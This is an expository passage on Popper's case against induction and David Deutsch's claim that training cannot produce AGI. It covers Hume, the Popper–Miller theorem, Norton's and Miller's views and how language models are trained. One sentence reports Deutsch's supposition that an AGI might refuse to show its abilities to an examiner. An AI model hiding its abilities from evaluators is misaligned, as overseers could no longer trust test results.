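# Popperian anti-inductivism and the claim that machine learning cannot yield AGI

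## The claim, the people who make it and the terms it uses

Anti-inductivism is the view that nobody, in science or in ordinary life, derives general knowledge from repeated observation. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) defended it for some sixty years against most of his profession. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, concludes from it that training will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks as people do. Training, the method engineers use to build today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, means adjusting a program's numerical parameters so that it scores better on a stated objective.

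### Induction, and what Popper put in its place

Induction is the supposed derivation of a general theory, or of its probability, from observed instances. For example, a naturalist who has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Such conclusions can be badly wrong. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that sees the farmer bring food every day and comes to expect food whenever he appears, until one day he kills it.

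The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing justifies the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone does not justify it, because seeing any number of white swans is consistent with there being a black one. Anyone who generalises must therefore also assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic does not establish that assumption either, since nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. The only other support for the assumption is that nature has been regular so far, but inferring that it will be regular tomorrow is itself a generalisation from observed cases to unobserved ones, so the argument is circular. Concluding only that nature will probably stay regular is circular too, because past frequencies bear on the future only if the same assumption holds. Hume concluded that people generalise out of habit,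 without a reason.

Popper accepted Hume's logical argument against induction, denied that people learn by inductive habit, and gave up the demand that knowledge be justified. In his theory, critical rationalism, knowledge grows by guessing and eliminating errors. Someone meets a problem and guesses a theory, called a conjecture, that goes beyond the evidence. The conjecture may come from anywhere, including a hunch or a dream. People then deduce predictions from the theory, and if a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. Unlike induction, this inference is valid. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can establish. A theory that survives its tests stays in use as the best guess available, but it has not been shown to be true or, in Popper's view, become any more probable. People use observation to test theories,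 and even then they need some theory to know what to look for. Velthoven and Marcus offer general relativity as an example of how far a conjecture can depart from what came before, since it replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space-time.

### How a language model is made

Most of the current dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model starts as a mathematical function whose parameters, often many billions of them, have random values. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the function assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the function gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when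 *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Any rules of grammar or facts of chemistry the finished model can use are there because they helped it predict tokens, not because anyone wrote them in.

Velthoven and Marcus describe this stage as filling in hidden words in a sentence, which fits some older models better than today's chatbots. The difference hardly matters for their purpose, since both kinds of model score higher when their output matches text that already exists.

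Their description fits the next stage less well. In reinforcement learning, engineers set the model tasks, let it produce many attempts, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. The scores may be based on human raters' preferences or come from a verifier, a program such as a proof checker that tests answers automatically. A high-scoring attempt need not match anything anyone has written. Mind Matters (2025), a site hostile to grand claims about AI, noted a new focus on such "post-training", and Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) connects trial-and-error learning with the newer models' apparent breakthroughs in problem-solving.

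After training, people use the model, normally with its parameters fixed. Before it answers, a recent model may write out long intermediate work, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. Surrounding software lets it search the web or run code, and the results are added to the text it predicts from. Whatever it works out this way lasts only as long as that text or any files it has saved, and changes the parameters only if engineers later train on it. This process looks rather like guessing and testing, and much of the dispute is about whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

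### The argument in numbered form

Deutsch and his followers make their case across books, essays and interviews, with varying emphasis. Put in order, it has five premises, of which the last two are also conclusions:

1. There is no induction.
2. Machine learning is induction, or else it can only rearrange what its data and its designers supply.
3. General intelligence is the creation of new explanatory knowledge, that is, of accounts of how and why things happen, as opposed to rules that only predict them.
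4. So training cannot produce AGI.
5. So arguments about the dangers of AGI are not about current AI systems or their successors.

Premise 1 is Popper's. Premise 2 needs both its halves because the first is awkward on its own. If induction does not exist, machines cannot be doing it, and nobody can fault them for it. Velthoven and Marcus run into this problem when they imagine a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and, having seen dogs mostly on grass, treats a green background as a sign of a dog. They write that this is identical to the method of inductivism, but then add that, strictly speaking, the program concludes nothing and formulates no general statement. The more charitable reading of premise 2 is that engineers *expect* general knowledge to come out of data, which it cannot, so any general knowledge a trained model displays must have come from the people who wrote the data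 or those who designed the program. On that reading, the argument relies mainly on the second half of the premise.

The main text for premise 3 is Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), where he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. He argues that adjusting probabilities in the light of evidence does not qualify because it can only tune or choose among guesses that somebody has already made. He reaches premise 4 in the same essay, writing that the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of a talk Deutsch gave, states more bluntly that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Velthoven and Marcus go further and say that current work leads away from AGI.

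The followers state premise 5 most plainly. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post whose author acknowledges writing it with a language model's help, claims that such models only remix their training text and concludes that they cannot lead to superintelligence. Premise 5 does not imply that AGI would be harmless, and Deutsch himself writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are".

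### Why Deutsch thinks AGI is possible

Deutsch, unlike many people who doubt that language models think, believes that a computer could. In his 2012 essay, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that AGI *must* be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as much detail as anyone likes, whatever the laws of physics require physical objects to do. The brain is a physical object, so some program does what the brain does. The philosopher John Searle had objected that describing the mind as a computer program is only a metaphor, like earlier generations' comparisons of it to steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor but follows from known physics. In the longer text, quoted in *[Link] David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he argues that both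 the camp that thought AGI impossible and the camp that thought it imminent were mistaken.

He also wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress at all in six decades, but he may not have thought AGI was far off. In the Oxford Martin School text, he agrees that a single idea may be all that is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

Deutsch's appeal to universality limits the objections he can make. A trained network is a program running on a general-purpose computer. If some program is an AGI, the argument from physics does not rule out that program being a network with the right parameters and enough memory. Deutsch therefore has to argue that training is not a way to find such a program. He cannot object, as Searle can, that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have a mind.

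### Two meanings of AGI

Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. In the capability sense, an AGI is a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, however it works internally. Sivers's notes on *Life 3.0* record the physicist Max Tegmark's definition as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. According to a commentary in *Nature*, AGI requires sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and language models already have them. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the commentary in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* in order to disagree with it. Usage is loose even among people who build tests. Hector Zenil, whose team devised one, told Nautilus that the most common definition is a machine that can do anything a human can, and that such definitions are not widely accepted.

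Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a universal explainer, an entity that can create any explanation that can be created. He considers every such entity a person, with a person's rights, whatever it runs on.

A system could meet the capability sense of AGI and still fail Deutsch's test. It might read medical scans, draft contracts, check bridge designs and do nearly every other task as well as good practitioners do, but only by recombining methods that people had already found. If it could never come up with a new explanation, Deutsch would call it a useful tool. A system that passed his test could also fail to meet the capability sense. Deutsch writes that an AGI could learn to win at chess and then choose not to, or invent a different game, or refuse to show any ability at all; an examiner who judged only by results would fail such a program.

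The two senses are nearly the same if Tegmark's "any" is taken literally, because thinking up a new explanation is itself a cognitive task, but they remain distinct if "any" is replaced with "most". The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a case on which both sides might agree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He focuses on the story behind the result, and above all on whether the system chose the problem for itself.

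### From Popper to the Conjecture Institute

Popper published *Logik der Forschung* (in English, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*) in Vienna in 1934 and the essay collection *Conjectures and Refutations* in 1963. His admirers Velthoven and Marcus concede that his ideas have been remarkably unsuccessful in academia, so the argument starts from a minority position in philosophy.

Deutsch came upon Popper as a student at Cambridge. After reading Russell, he wrote an essay on the importance of doing induction properly and showed it to his tutor, a historian, who asked whether "that Popper chappy" had not proved induction wrong. Deutsch told Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that he needed about four years and several more of Popper's books to understand the answer. Peach, in the *Philosophy Now* interview *David Deutsch*, describes his first book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), as combining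 quantum physics, evolution, epistemology and computation in one worldview. *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) gives the universality of human minds a central place, and in a passage quoted on Haggstrom's blog (2022), Deutsch uses that universality to rule out superhuman minds that would end the human era. The 2012 essay, published in the magazine *Aeon*, applied these ideas directly to AGI. The 2019 essay, written for the collection *Possible Minds*, added the case against training by reward.

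Others had already taken up parts of the view or soon did. The philosopher David Miller, who worked with Popper on a proof against inductive probability in the 1980s, argues in *Machine Guessing I* that machine learning tells us little about the problem of induction. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) adopts Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to explain. The paper treats the ability to generate such explanations as a key challenge in building AGI.

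Much of the rest of the literature is podcasts and forum essays, such as *AGI isn't close*, an entry for a Future Fund prize. Since the mid-2020s the circle has also had an organisation, the Conjecture Institute, with Deutsch among its advisers. In *My Weekend at "Rat Fest"*, the science journalist Horgan (2025) reported that almost eighty people were at its annual meeting in Philadelphia. He liked them, but complained that they cited Popper and Deutsch as if the two were infallible, even though the movement is founded on the idea of fallibility. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, the institute says it has sixteen Fellows, one of whom, Carlos De la Guardia, is applying these ideas to the problem of creating an AGI.

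## Popper's argument that induction does not exist, and the objections

Popper put his view most bluntly in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), the text of a lecture given at Cambridge in 1953: "Induction, i.e. inference based on many observations, is a myth." This claim combines two theses. The logical thesis is that observations never entail a general theory or even make one probable. The psychological thesis is that people and animals do not get their expectations from repetition. Popper told his audience that they could forget nearly everything he had said about psychology and still accept the logical thesis.

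The argument about AI needs the psychological thesis, or something close to it. If induction were merely invalid, a person or a program could still perform it and might still arrive at true theories. Anyone who wants to conclude that machines cannot learn by induction therefore has to show that learning by induction does not exist.

### The logical thesis

Hume had argued that any defence of induction is circular, but Popper preferred to say that it leads to an infinite regress. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces the argument from Popper's drafts of 1930–33 to *Logik der Forschung*. Inferring a law from observations requires a principle of induction, such as Hume's assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. That principle is itself a general claim about the world. If it too comes from experience, inferring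 it requires a second principle, about principles of the first sort, and the second requires a third, and so on. Popper chose this form because Russell had shown that self-referential sentences can produce paradoxes, and he did not want anyone to dismiss Hume's circle as another such paradox.

Other philosophers of the time accepted Hume's argument and kept induction anyway. Russell relied on a set of postulates about nature, one of which denied that causes act at a distance. Hans Reichenbach, who thought science impossible without induction, compared the scientist to a man who casts his net in an unknown sea because he will certainly catch nothing otherwise. Norton rejects Popper's theory of science, but he considers it the most responsible reaction to Hume of the 1930s, because Popper at least tried to do without induction, which he could not justify.

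Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works on machine learning, points out in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* that the logical thesis concerns entailment, the relation in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The thesis therefore excludes less than it may seem to. It is reasonable to argue that Susan will be late today because she has been late before, though this is not a proof. People can also guess that all swans are white without contradicting the thesis.

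### Why repetition needs a point of view

Popper rejected Hume's view that people generalise out of a habit formed by repetition. Some of his objections are everyday observations. Practising a hard passage lets a pianist play it without attending to her fingers, but it does not make her believe in a law. The habits of walking and of feeding at certain hours begin before repetition can play any part. A single experience may also be enough to create an expectation. Popper cites a 1933 German report on the development of dogs, in which the experimenter held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some puppies. They sniffed once, ran away, and could not be induced to sniff it again. A few days later, the mere sight of a cigarette, or even of a rolled piece of white paper, made them bound away sneezing.

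Hume's answer to such cases was that one observation can suffice if many earlier ones have already taught the observer to expect similar causes to have similar effects. Popper replied that puppies have not lived long enough to make that many observations.

These are empirical points, and Popper did not rest his case on them. He even allowed that bare repetition may now and then create an expectation, as when someone who never noticed the clock ticking notices that it has stopped. His main argument is that repetition *could not* be the source of all expectations, whatever the experiments show:

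1. No two events are exactly the same, so one can repeat another only by resembling it.
2. Events resemble each other only from some point of view. What strikes a person as the same thing again may not strike a spider that way.
3. A learner must therefore have a point of view, that is, some interests or expectations, before anything can be a repetition for it.
4. That point of view cannot have come wholly from earlier repetitions, because those also had to be repetitions *for the learner*, and so required a point of view of their own.

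In the puppies' case, the first encounter involved a smell, a glow and a white cylinder, but also a hand, a room and a time of day. Clean paper does not smell of smoke, so their fleeing from it showed that they had classed it with the cigarette by its look. Nothing in the first encounter required them to use that class instead of "things held in a hand" or "things that happen in the morning".

Popper thought the regress ends with expectations that organisms are born with. Organisms have inborn responses suited to events that have not happened yet, and he was willing to call these responses expectations, or even knowledge. In this sense, a newborn baby expects to be fed. This expectation comes before any experience, but it may be false, because the parents may abandon the baby. Popper thought that people and animals also have a quite general inborn expectation that they will find regularities,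 and that they look for regularities without waiting for experience to impress them on the mind.

This argument is hard to fault when it is directed at the idea that a mind starts with nothing in it. But Popper says that a point of view cannot be *merely* the result of repetition, so repetition could still teach a good deal to a learner who already has one. A slower puppy might need three bad cigarettes before it runs at the sight of white paper. An inductivist would say that it generalised from three instances, helped by an inborn tendency to class things by their look. Popper would say that it guessed early and that the guess survived two tests. If the inductivist admits that the tendency is inborn, the similarity argument gives no reason to prefer Popper's description.

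### The induction machine

Popper himself considered the obvious counterexample, an "induction machine" placed in a simple world, such as one made up of sequences of coloured counters. The machine learns that world's laws of succession from repetition. If a machine can do this, there seems to be no logical reason why people cannot. Popper had "no doubt" that someone could build such a machine. He replied that its architects must already have solved the problem of similarity for it by deciding what its world consists of, which things in it count as alike, and what kinds of law it should look for.

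Popper returned to the machine in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he wrote mainly in the 1950s and published in 1983. In a passage that Masrani quotes at length, Popper describes a world of one-inch balls that roll out of a pipe, one every second. The balls are of different metals and colours. The builders can arrange for steel balls always to come in threes, or for every hundred steel balls to include ten blue, twenty green, thirty red and forty yellow. The machine has a magnetic needle to tell the metals apart, a colour detector and some counters. He grants that it could formulate hypotheses, test them, eliminate the bad ones and in this way "learn from experience". He adds that nobody can find out by induction whether the world is of a kind in which the machine's method succeeds.

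Popper concedes a lot here. He says that the builders adjust the machine to the *kind* of law it will meet, not to the actual laws. They need not know that steel balls come in threes, because the machine can discover this and report it. So a program can end up containing general knowledge that its designers lacked and that nobody wrote into its data. Premise 2 of the argument about AI relies mostly on the view that training only rearranges what people have supplied. That view is stronger than anything Popper claims in these passages.

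A defender can still make a weaker claim, that the machine never goes beyond the framework its makers gave it. Popper's machine has no scales, so it can never detect that some of the balls are hollow. How much this limits a real system depends on how much its makers have settled in advance. The builders of a language model choose the tokens, the layout of the network and the objective, but they leave training to determine, within the limits of those choices, which words or situations are alike. Masrani considers machine learning a tool that finds patterns and does not theorise, and he says it succeeds because people apply it to datasets they have chosen for having the right sort of pattern. This explanation fits his example of a hospital that plans its December staffing from the patient numbers of earlier Decembers. It fits less well when the data are a large part of the public internet,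 most of which the builders have never read.

The puppies did not choose their framework either, so having one supplied from outside does not set machines apart from animals. If a learner with an inherited framework can never discover anything new, then neither puppies nor people can. Popper did see a difference between kinds of learner. He said that an amoeba and Einstein both proceed by trial and error, but that Einstein looks for his own mistakes. Machines may be like the amoeba in this respect, but Popper gives no argument in the passages on the induction machine that they must be.

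### The Popper–Miller theorem

Many inductivists gave up on certainty long ago. They say that observations make a theory more *probable*, and they appeal to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Popper had always replied that moving from certainty to probability does not save induction. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, a two-page paper in *Nature*, Popper and Miller (1983) claimed to have proved this. They remarked that such proofs had been published and ignored since Hume's in 1739.

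Let *h* be a hypothesis and *e* some evidence. The support that *e* gives *h* is the amount by which it raises the probability of *h*:

s(h, e) = P(h | e) − P(h)

Now split *h* into two weaker statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e". Together they amount to *h*: if *e* is false, the first statement requires *h* to be true, and if *e* is true, the second does. At least one of the two statements is bound to be true, so their probabilities add up to 1 + P(h). The same holds after one learns *e*, with P(h | e) in place of P(h). Subtracting the old sum from the new gives

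s(h, e) = s(h or e, e) + s(h or not-e, e)

The first term is never negative. Since *e* entails "h or e", learning *e* raises the probability of "h or e" to 1, so its support is 1 − P(h or e).

For the second term, note that once one knows *e*, "h or not-e" is true only if *h* is, so its new probability is P(h | e). Before that, it was false only in the case where *e* is true and *h* is false. That case has probability P(e)(1 − P(h | e)), so the old probability was 1 minus that amount. Subtracting the old probability from the new gives

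s(h or not-e, e) = −(1 − P(h | e))(1 − P(e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the whole is never positive.

Take one roll of a fair die, with "six" as the hypothesis and "even" as the evidence:

| Statement | True if the roll is | Probability before | Probability given "even" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| six or even | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| six or not even | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

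The total of 1/6 is 1/2 − 1/3, as the theorem requires. Popper and Miller argue that the rise in the probability of "six or even" is purely deductive, because the evidence entails that statement. They take "six or not even" to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, because it is exactly what one has to add to "even" to get "six". The evidence counts *against* this part. They concluded that the result is "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability" (quoted in Eells, 1988, *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*).

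The algebra is correct, and the published objections mostly concern the names Popper and Miller gave to the parts. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* surveys the exchange and cites Howson and Franklin's 1994 remark that philosophers have almost uniformly rejected "h or not-e" as the part of *h* that goes beyond *e*. The main reason is that a hypothesis has consequences that follow from neither part alone. In the die example, "six" entails "more than three", which does not follow from "even", since the roll could be a two, or from "six or not even", since it could be a one. "More than three" goes beyond the evidence in any ordinary sense, yet learning that the roll is even raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

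The label "deductive support" has also drawn criticism. The philosopher Donald Gillies had defended the theorem in 1986 by equating the rise in the probability of "h or e" with deductive support. Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, objected to the way the argument picks out a deductive part of support. According to Intellectual Mathematics's account of the objection, Gillies's reading lets any evidence give deductive support to practically any hypothesis, including one that it refutes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a die will land on five, and the roll turns out even. The probability of "five or even" rises from 2/3 to 1, so "five" would receive deductive support of 1/3 from evidence that rules it out.

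One objection that fails comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who found it suspicious that part of a hypothesis should follow from evidence that refutes the whole. Intellectual Mathematics answers that this is normal. If space turns out not to obey Euclid's parallel postulate, Euclidean geometry as a whole is false, but the early theorems that do not use the postulate still hold.

Popper and Miller replied to their critics in 1987. They accepted that a hypothesis has consequences that follow from neither part, but denied that this refuted their argument. In every case of positive support, they argued, the hypothesis and the evidence overlap, meaning that some informative statement follows from both. For example, "more than three" and "even" both entail "neither one nor three". They said nobody had shown that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with which it shares nothing.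 They also challenged the critics to give a better definition of the part that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics regards both replies as evasions.

*Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* explains why no critic could have produced the example Popper and Miller asked for. Two statements share no informative consequence only if one must be true whenever the other is false. A hypothesis that shares none with "the roll is even" must therefore be true on every odd roll, so learning that the roll is even cannot raise its probability. Their definition of pure induction thus covers only hypotheses that the evidence cannot make more probable. The paper calls this view of induction untenable, and it is hard to disagree.

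Even if one accepts their labels for the parts, the total increase in probability is the same. "Six" is still twice as probable once one knows that the roll is even, and the effect extends to events that have not happened yet. If a coin is drawn at random from a bag holding an ordinary coin and a two-headed coin, and it lands heads, the probability that its next flip will land heads rises from 3/4 to 5/6. A program that uses Bayes' rule can work this out and bet on it. The calculation assumes that the bag held those two coins and that each coin has the same chance of landing heads on every flip, and the first flip did not supply these assumptions. Popper had already made this point about the induction machine, and it is a better argument than the theorem.

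### Norton's case for induction

Norton thinks the mistake came much earlier, when Popper supposed that science could do without induction. His evidence is what scientists write when they have to defend their work. Darwin's *Origin of Species* contains the word "prediction" seven times. Darwin argued from an analogy with pigeon breeding and from the range of facts his theory explains, saying that a false theory could hardly explain them so well. Opponents of evolution later used Popper's criterion, that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, to call evolution unscientific. The US National Academy of Sciences answered in 2008 with evidence from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA, and concluded that it is so strong that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has nearly 2,400 pages and mentions Popper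 in one sentence. It grades many of its findings by probability, with "virtually certain" meaning 99 to 100 per cent.

A follower of Popper could also cite these documents, since by Norton's own account the Academy gave the most prominence to Tiktaalik, a fossil of an intermediate form that biologists had predicted. But Norton is right that the documents weigh evidence for their conclusions and do not merely report that the theories have survived testing so far.

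Climate forecasts also illustrate a difficulty that the philosopher Wesley Salmon raised in 1981. It makes sense to act on a forecast only if there is some reason to think it true. On Popper's account, the tests a theory has passed give no reason to expect it to pass the next one. In his lecture, Popper defends relying on well-tested theories on the grounds that we have no more rational option. But someone could invent a rival theory today that fits every past observation and makes the opposite forecast, and everyone would still rely on the old one. If past success is no evidence about the future, it is hard to see why that choice is rational.

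Norton also disputes Popper's picture of Einstein as a model scientist who proposes bold theories and criticises them mercilessly. In 1913 Einstein published an early version of general relativity with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 seconds of arc per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian theory. There is no record that this troubled him, and he kept the theory for two more years. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller announced experimental results contradicting special relativity. Einstein agreed that they would be fatal if confirmed, but said he would happily bet against them. In 1952 he wrote to Max Born that the equations of general relativity would be convincing even if all three of its famous tests had found nothing.

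Popper's view was less crude than the one this evidence refutes. He said in the 1953 lecture that some dogmatism is necessary, because people who accept defeat too easily may never find out that they were nearly right. But he also complained in that lecture that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one. The same objection applies to a description of science that fits both the physicist who drops a refuted theory and the physicist who keeps it. Popper can avoid the objection by offering his method as advice rather than as a description. Norton replies that scientists have almost universally ignored the advice and do not seem to have suffered.

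Norton also has his own solution to Hume's problem, the material theory of induction. Hume, Russell and Popper all assumed that induction can be good only if a universal rule determines which inferences are good. Norton denies that any such rule exists and argues that an inference is good because of facts about its subject matter. Darwin could argue from domestic pigeons to wild animals because both inherit traits that affect which animals survive. Those facts made the inference sound, not a general rule about analogies. If there is no universal principle of induction to justify, neither Hume's circle nor Popper's regress arises. The evidence for the background facts relies on further facts, and in a mature science these relations of support form a network with no bottom layer.

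It is doubtful that this solves Hume's problem. "Animals inherit traits" is itself a generalisation about countless animals nobody has examined, and the facts that support it are generalisations too. Norton argues at length in a 2024 book that no harmful circle or regress results. A sceptic can still ask why generalisations that all support one another should be right about what nobody has observed. But Norton and Popper both deny that any all-purpose rule leads from observations alone to theories, and this is the point that matters most for machines. Norton thinks that anyone who generalises also needs facts about the subject, while Popper thinks they need expectations that precede the observations.

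### Miller's case against learning by repetition

Miller wrote his paper before Norton's chapter appeared, but it contains the reply a critical rationalist would give. Part of that reply is that being rational differs from being justified. Scientists put forward claims about the world that they intend to be true, and criticise them by deduction. Science needs nothing more to be rational. On this view, the climate scientists may be right about warming and mistaken only in thinking that their evidence justifies their claims.

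The rest of the reply sharpens the similarity argument. An animal does something, *a*, and a good result, *c*, follows. To learn from its success, the animal must arrive at a rule of the form "actions of type X are followed by outcomes of type Z". But *a* belongs to any number of types. An animal that pressed a lever may also have pressed it with its left paw, in the morning, and just after a noise in the corridor. Nothing in *a* or *c* determines which type matters.

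Further trials narrow the choice but never settle it. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the straight line y = x, but also on the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 10 instead of 4 when x is 4. A fourth point would rule out at least one of these and leave infinitely many other curves. Miller concludes that "induction" is a label for innumerable unrelated ways of generalising, which give different results from the same experience, rather than the name of a method.

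Miller adds that an inborn confidence that *some* regularity exists does not help by itself. The learner needs at least a list of candidate types of action and outcome that it can tell apart, and the expectation that one of these actions goes with one of these outcomes. Heredity may provide such a list where survival depends on it. Otherwise the learner has to guess. Miller holds that experience can exclude hypotheses but cannot suggest them. He admits that this gives no recipe for success, because the features worth generalising are those that figure in hypotheses that will survive later tests, and nobody can identify them in advance.

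This argument is weaker against Norton than it may appear, because he can agree that experience alone does not determine what to infer. In his theory, facts already known about the subject determine that. Darwin knew which features of a pigeon mattered because he knew something about heredity. Miller would say that this knowledge was itself once a guess, and Norton would say that evidence has supported it since. They disagree about whether a guess that has survived many tests deserves more confidence than one that has survived none. Neither believes that learning from data is possible without assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorem is a closely related result about learning algorithms.

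### What this leaves open for machines

Miller thinks it would be absurd to deny that experience plays a part in learning. He gives the example of a child, who inherits many of the abilities needed for language but whose early years of listening determine which language it speaks. Miller holds that the child cannot learn this by repetition, so it must learn by making guesses that experience corrects. But if a child can learn a language with inherited abilities and a few years of listening, his argument cannot by itself rule out that a program could do so with different built-in abilities and a great deal of text.

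Miller thinks learning machines may be impressive engineering but have no "methodological significance", and he rejects Gillies's later view that their success counts against Popper. But if a machine can learn without giving any evidence that induction exists, then showing that induction does not exist gives no reason to think the machine isn't learning.

Two parts of Popper's argument survive the objections: data never justify a theory, and nobody learns from data without assumptions. A trained network is consistent with both. Its builders do not have to prove that its generalisations are true, and it starts with many assumptions in its architecture, objective and training procedure. If such a network produced a correct new theory of some disease, Popper would say that the data had not justified it, as he said of Einstein's theories. Doctors could still test the theory like any other guess.

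Deriving a limit on machines from this requires a further premise. One could be that the assumptions engineers build in are too narrow to allow new explanations. Another could be that only a mind able to criticise and replace its own assumptions can create explanations, and that training never produces such a mind. Either may be true, but Popper's arguments about puppies and coloured counters do not establish them, since people also start with assumptions they did not choose.

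## Deutsch's step from "no induction" to "no AGI by training"

Popper's arguments do not distinguish a trained program from a person, so they are not enough to show that training cannot produce AGI. Deutsch tries to complete the case with an account of what makes an explanation good and what kind of entity can create one. He then gives several arguments that training cannot produce such an entity.

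### What makes an explanation good

Popper distinguished scientific theories from others by whether they could be refuted. In his 2009 TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch objects that myths can be refuted too. In one Greek myth, Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that compels her to return to him every year. Each time she does, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold and barren. If her grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once. A Greek who learned that Australia is warmest when Greece is coldest would have known that the myth was false.

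He could also have easily repaired the myth by supposing that Demeter banishes the heat around her to the other hemisphere. Deutsch invents another version, in which Persephone escapes and returns every spring for revenge, cooling Hades' realm and driving its heat up to the surface, where it makes summer. This version fits the same observations as the original, but its account of what the gods are doing is nearly the opposite. Observing the seasons gives no reason to prefer a marriage contract to an escape. The Greeks could have kept revising the myth to fit new evidence without getting any closer to understanding the seasons.

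The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Physicists know independently that a surface tilted away from a source of heat warms less, and that a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing in the same direction. The tilt also explains why the sun's height in the sky changes over the year, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If travellers had found the same season in both, no small change could have saved the theory. Deutsch calls such explanations hard to vary, and he considers the search for them the origin of all progress. He regards a claim that a statistical trend will continue as no better than an appeal to magic unless it comes with a hard-to-vary account of the trend's cause.

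Nobody has yet defined the criterion precisely. Daniel Elton, who tries to apply it to neural networks in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points out that any explanation can be turned into any other with enough additions and deletions, so "hard to vary" has meaning only relative to a limited set of permitted changes. He also distinguishes how much a theory can change while keeping its predictions, as with Persephone's escape, from how much it must change to fit new data, as with Demeter's banished heat. Simplicity does not capture the idea either, since "Demeter did it" is very simple but easy to vary.

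Elton puts scientific theories and trained models in one class because both take in observations and give out predictions. By Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary, a neural network then looks like a terrible explanation, since its builders could change many of its parameters with little effect on its predictions. But nobody offers a list of parameters as an explanation, just as no physicist offers the connections in her brain as one. Deutsch's criterion applies to the theories the physicist writes down, and it should apply in the same way to any theories a network writes down.

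### The universal explainer

According to Velthoven and Marcus, Deutsch holds that any AI system that created new explanatory knowledge would already be an AGI. On this view, no program could create new explanations in chemistry but in no other field.

Deutsch supports this universality with the theory of computation. He argues that because any universal computer can emulate any other, human brains can think anything an AGI can, and technology can supply any extra speed or memory they need. But an old laptop is also universal in this sense, and it explains nothing. Even if a brain could run any explaining program, the program it actually runs might not be able to create every explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that some people cannot manage intellectually hard tasks. Deutsch answered by distinguishing the brain's hardware from its software, which includes a person's ideas.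 If the obstacle is in the software, it does not show that the brain itself has a limit.

In the abridged essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch also argues from biology that, because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This does not follow. If explaining took four components and chimpanzees already had three, the differences in DNA would code only for the fourth, which might be useless alone.

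One merit of the all-or-nothing view is that it makes the case against training refutable. If the view is right, a single new explanation created by a trained system would show that training can produce an AGI.

### The calendar

In the full text of his 2012 essay, Deutsch recalls seeing on thousands of consecutive occasions that the year on the calendar began with "19". When it first began with "20", he was not surprised, because his expectation came from knowing how calendars work. Someone who simply expected the future to be like the past would have been surprised.

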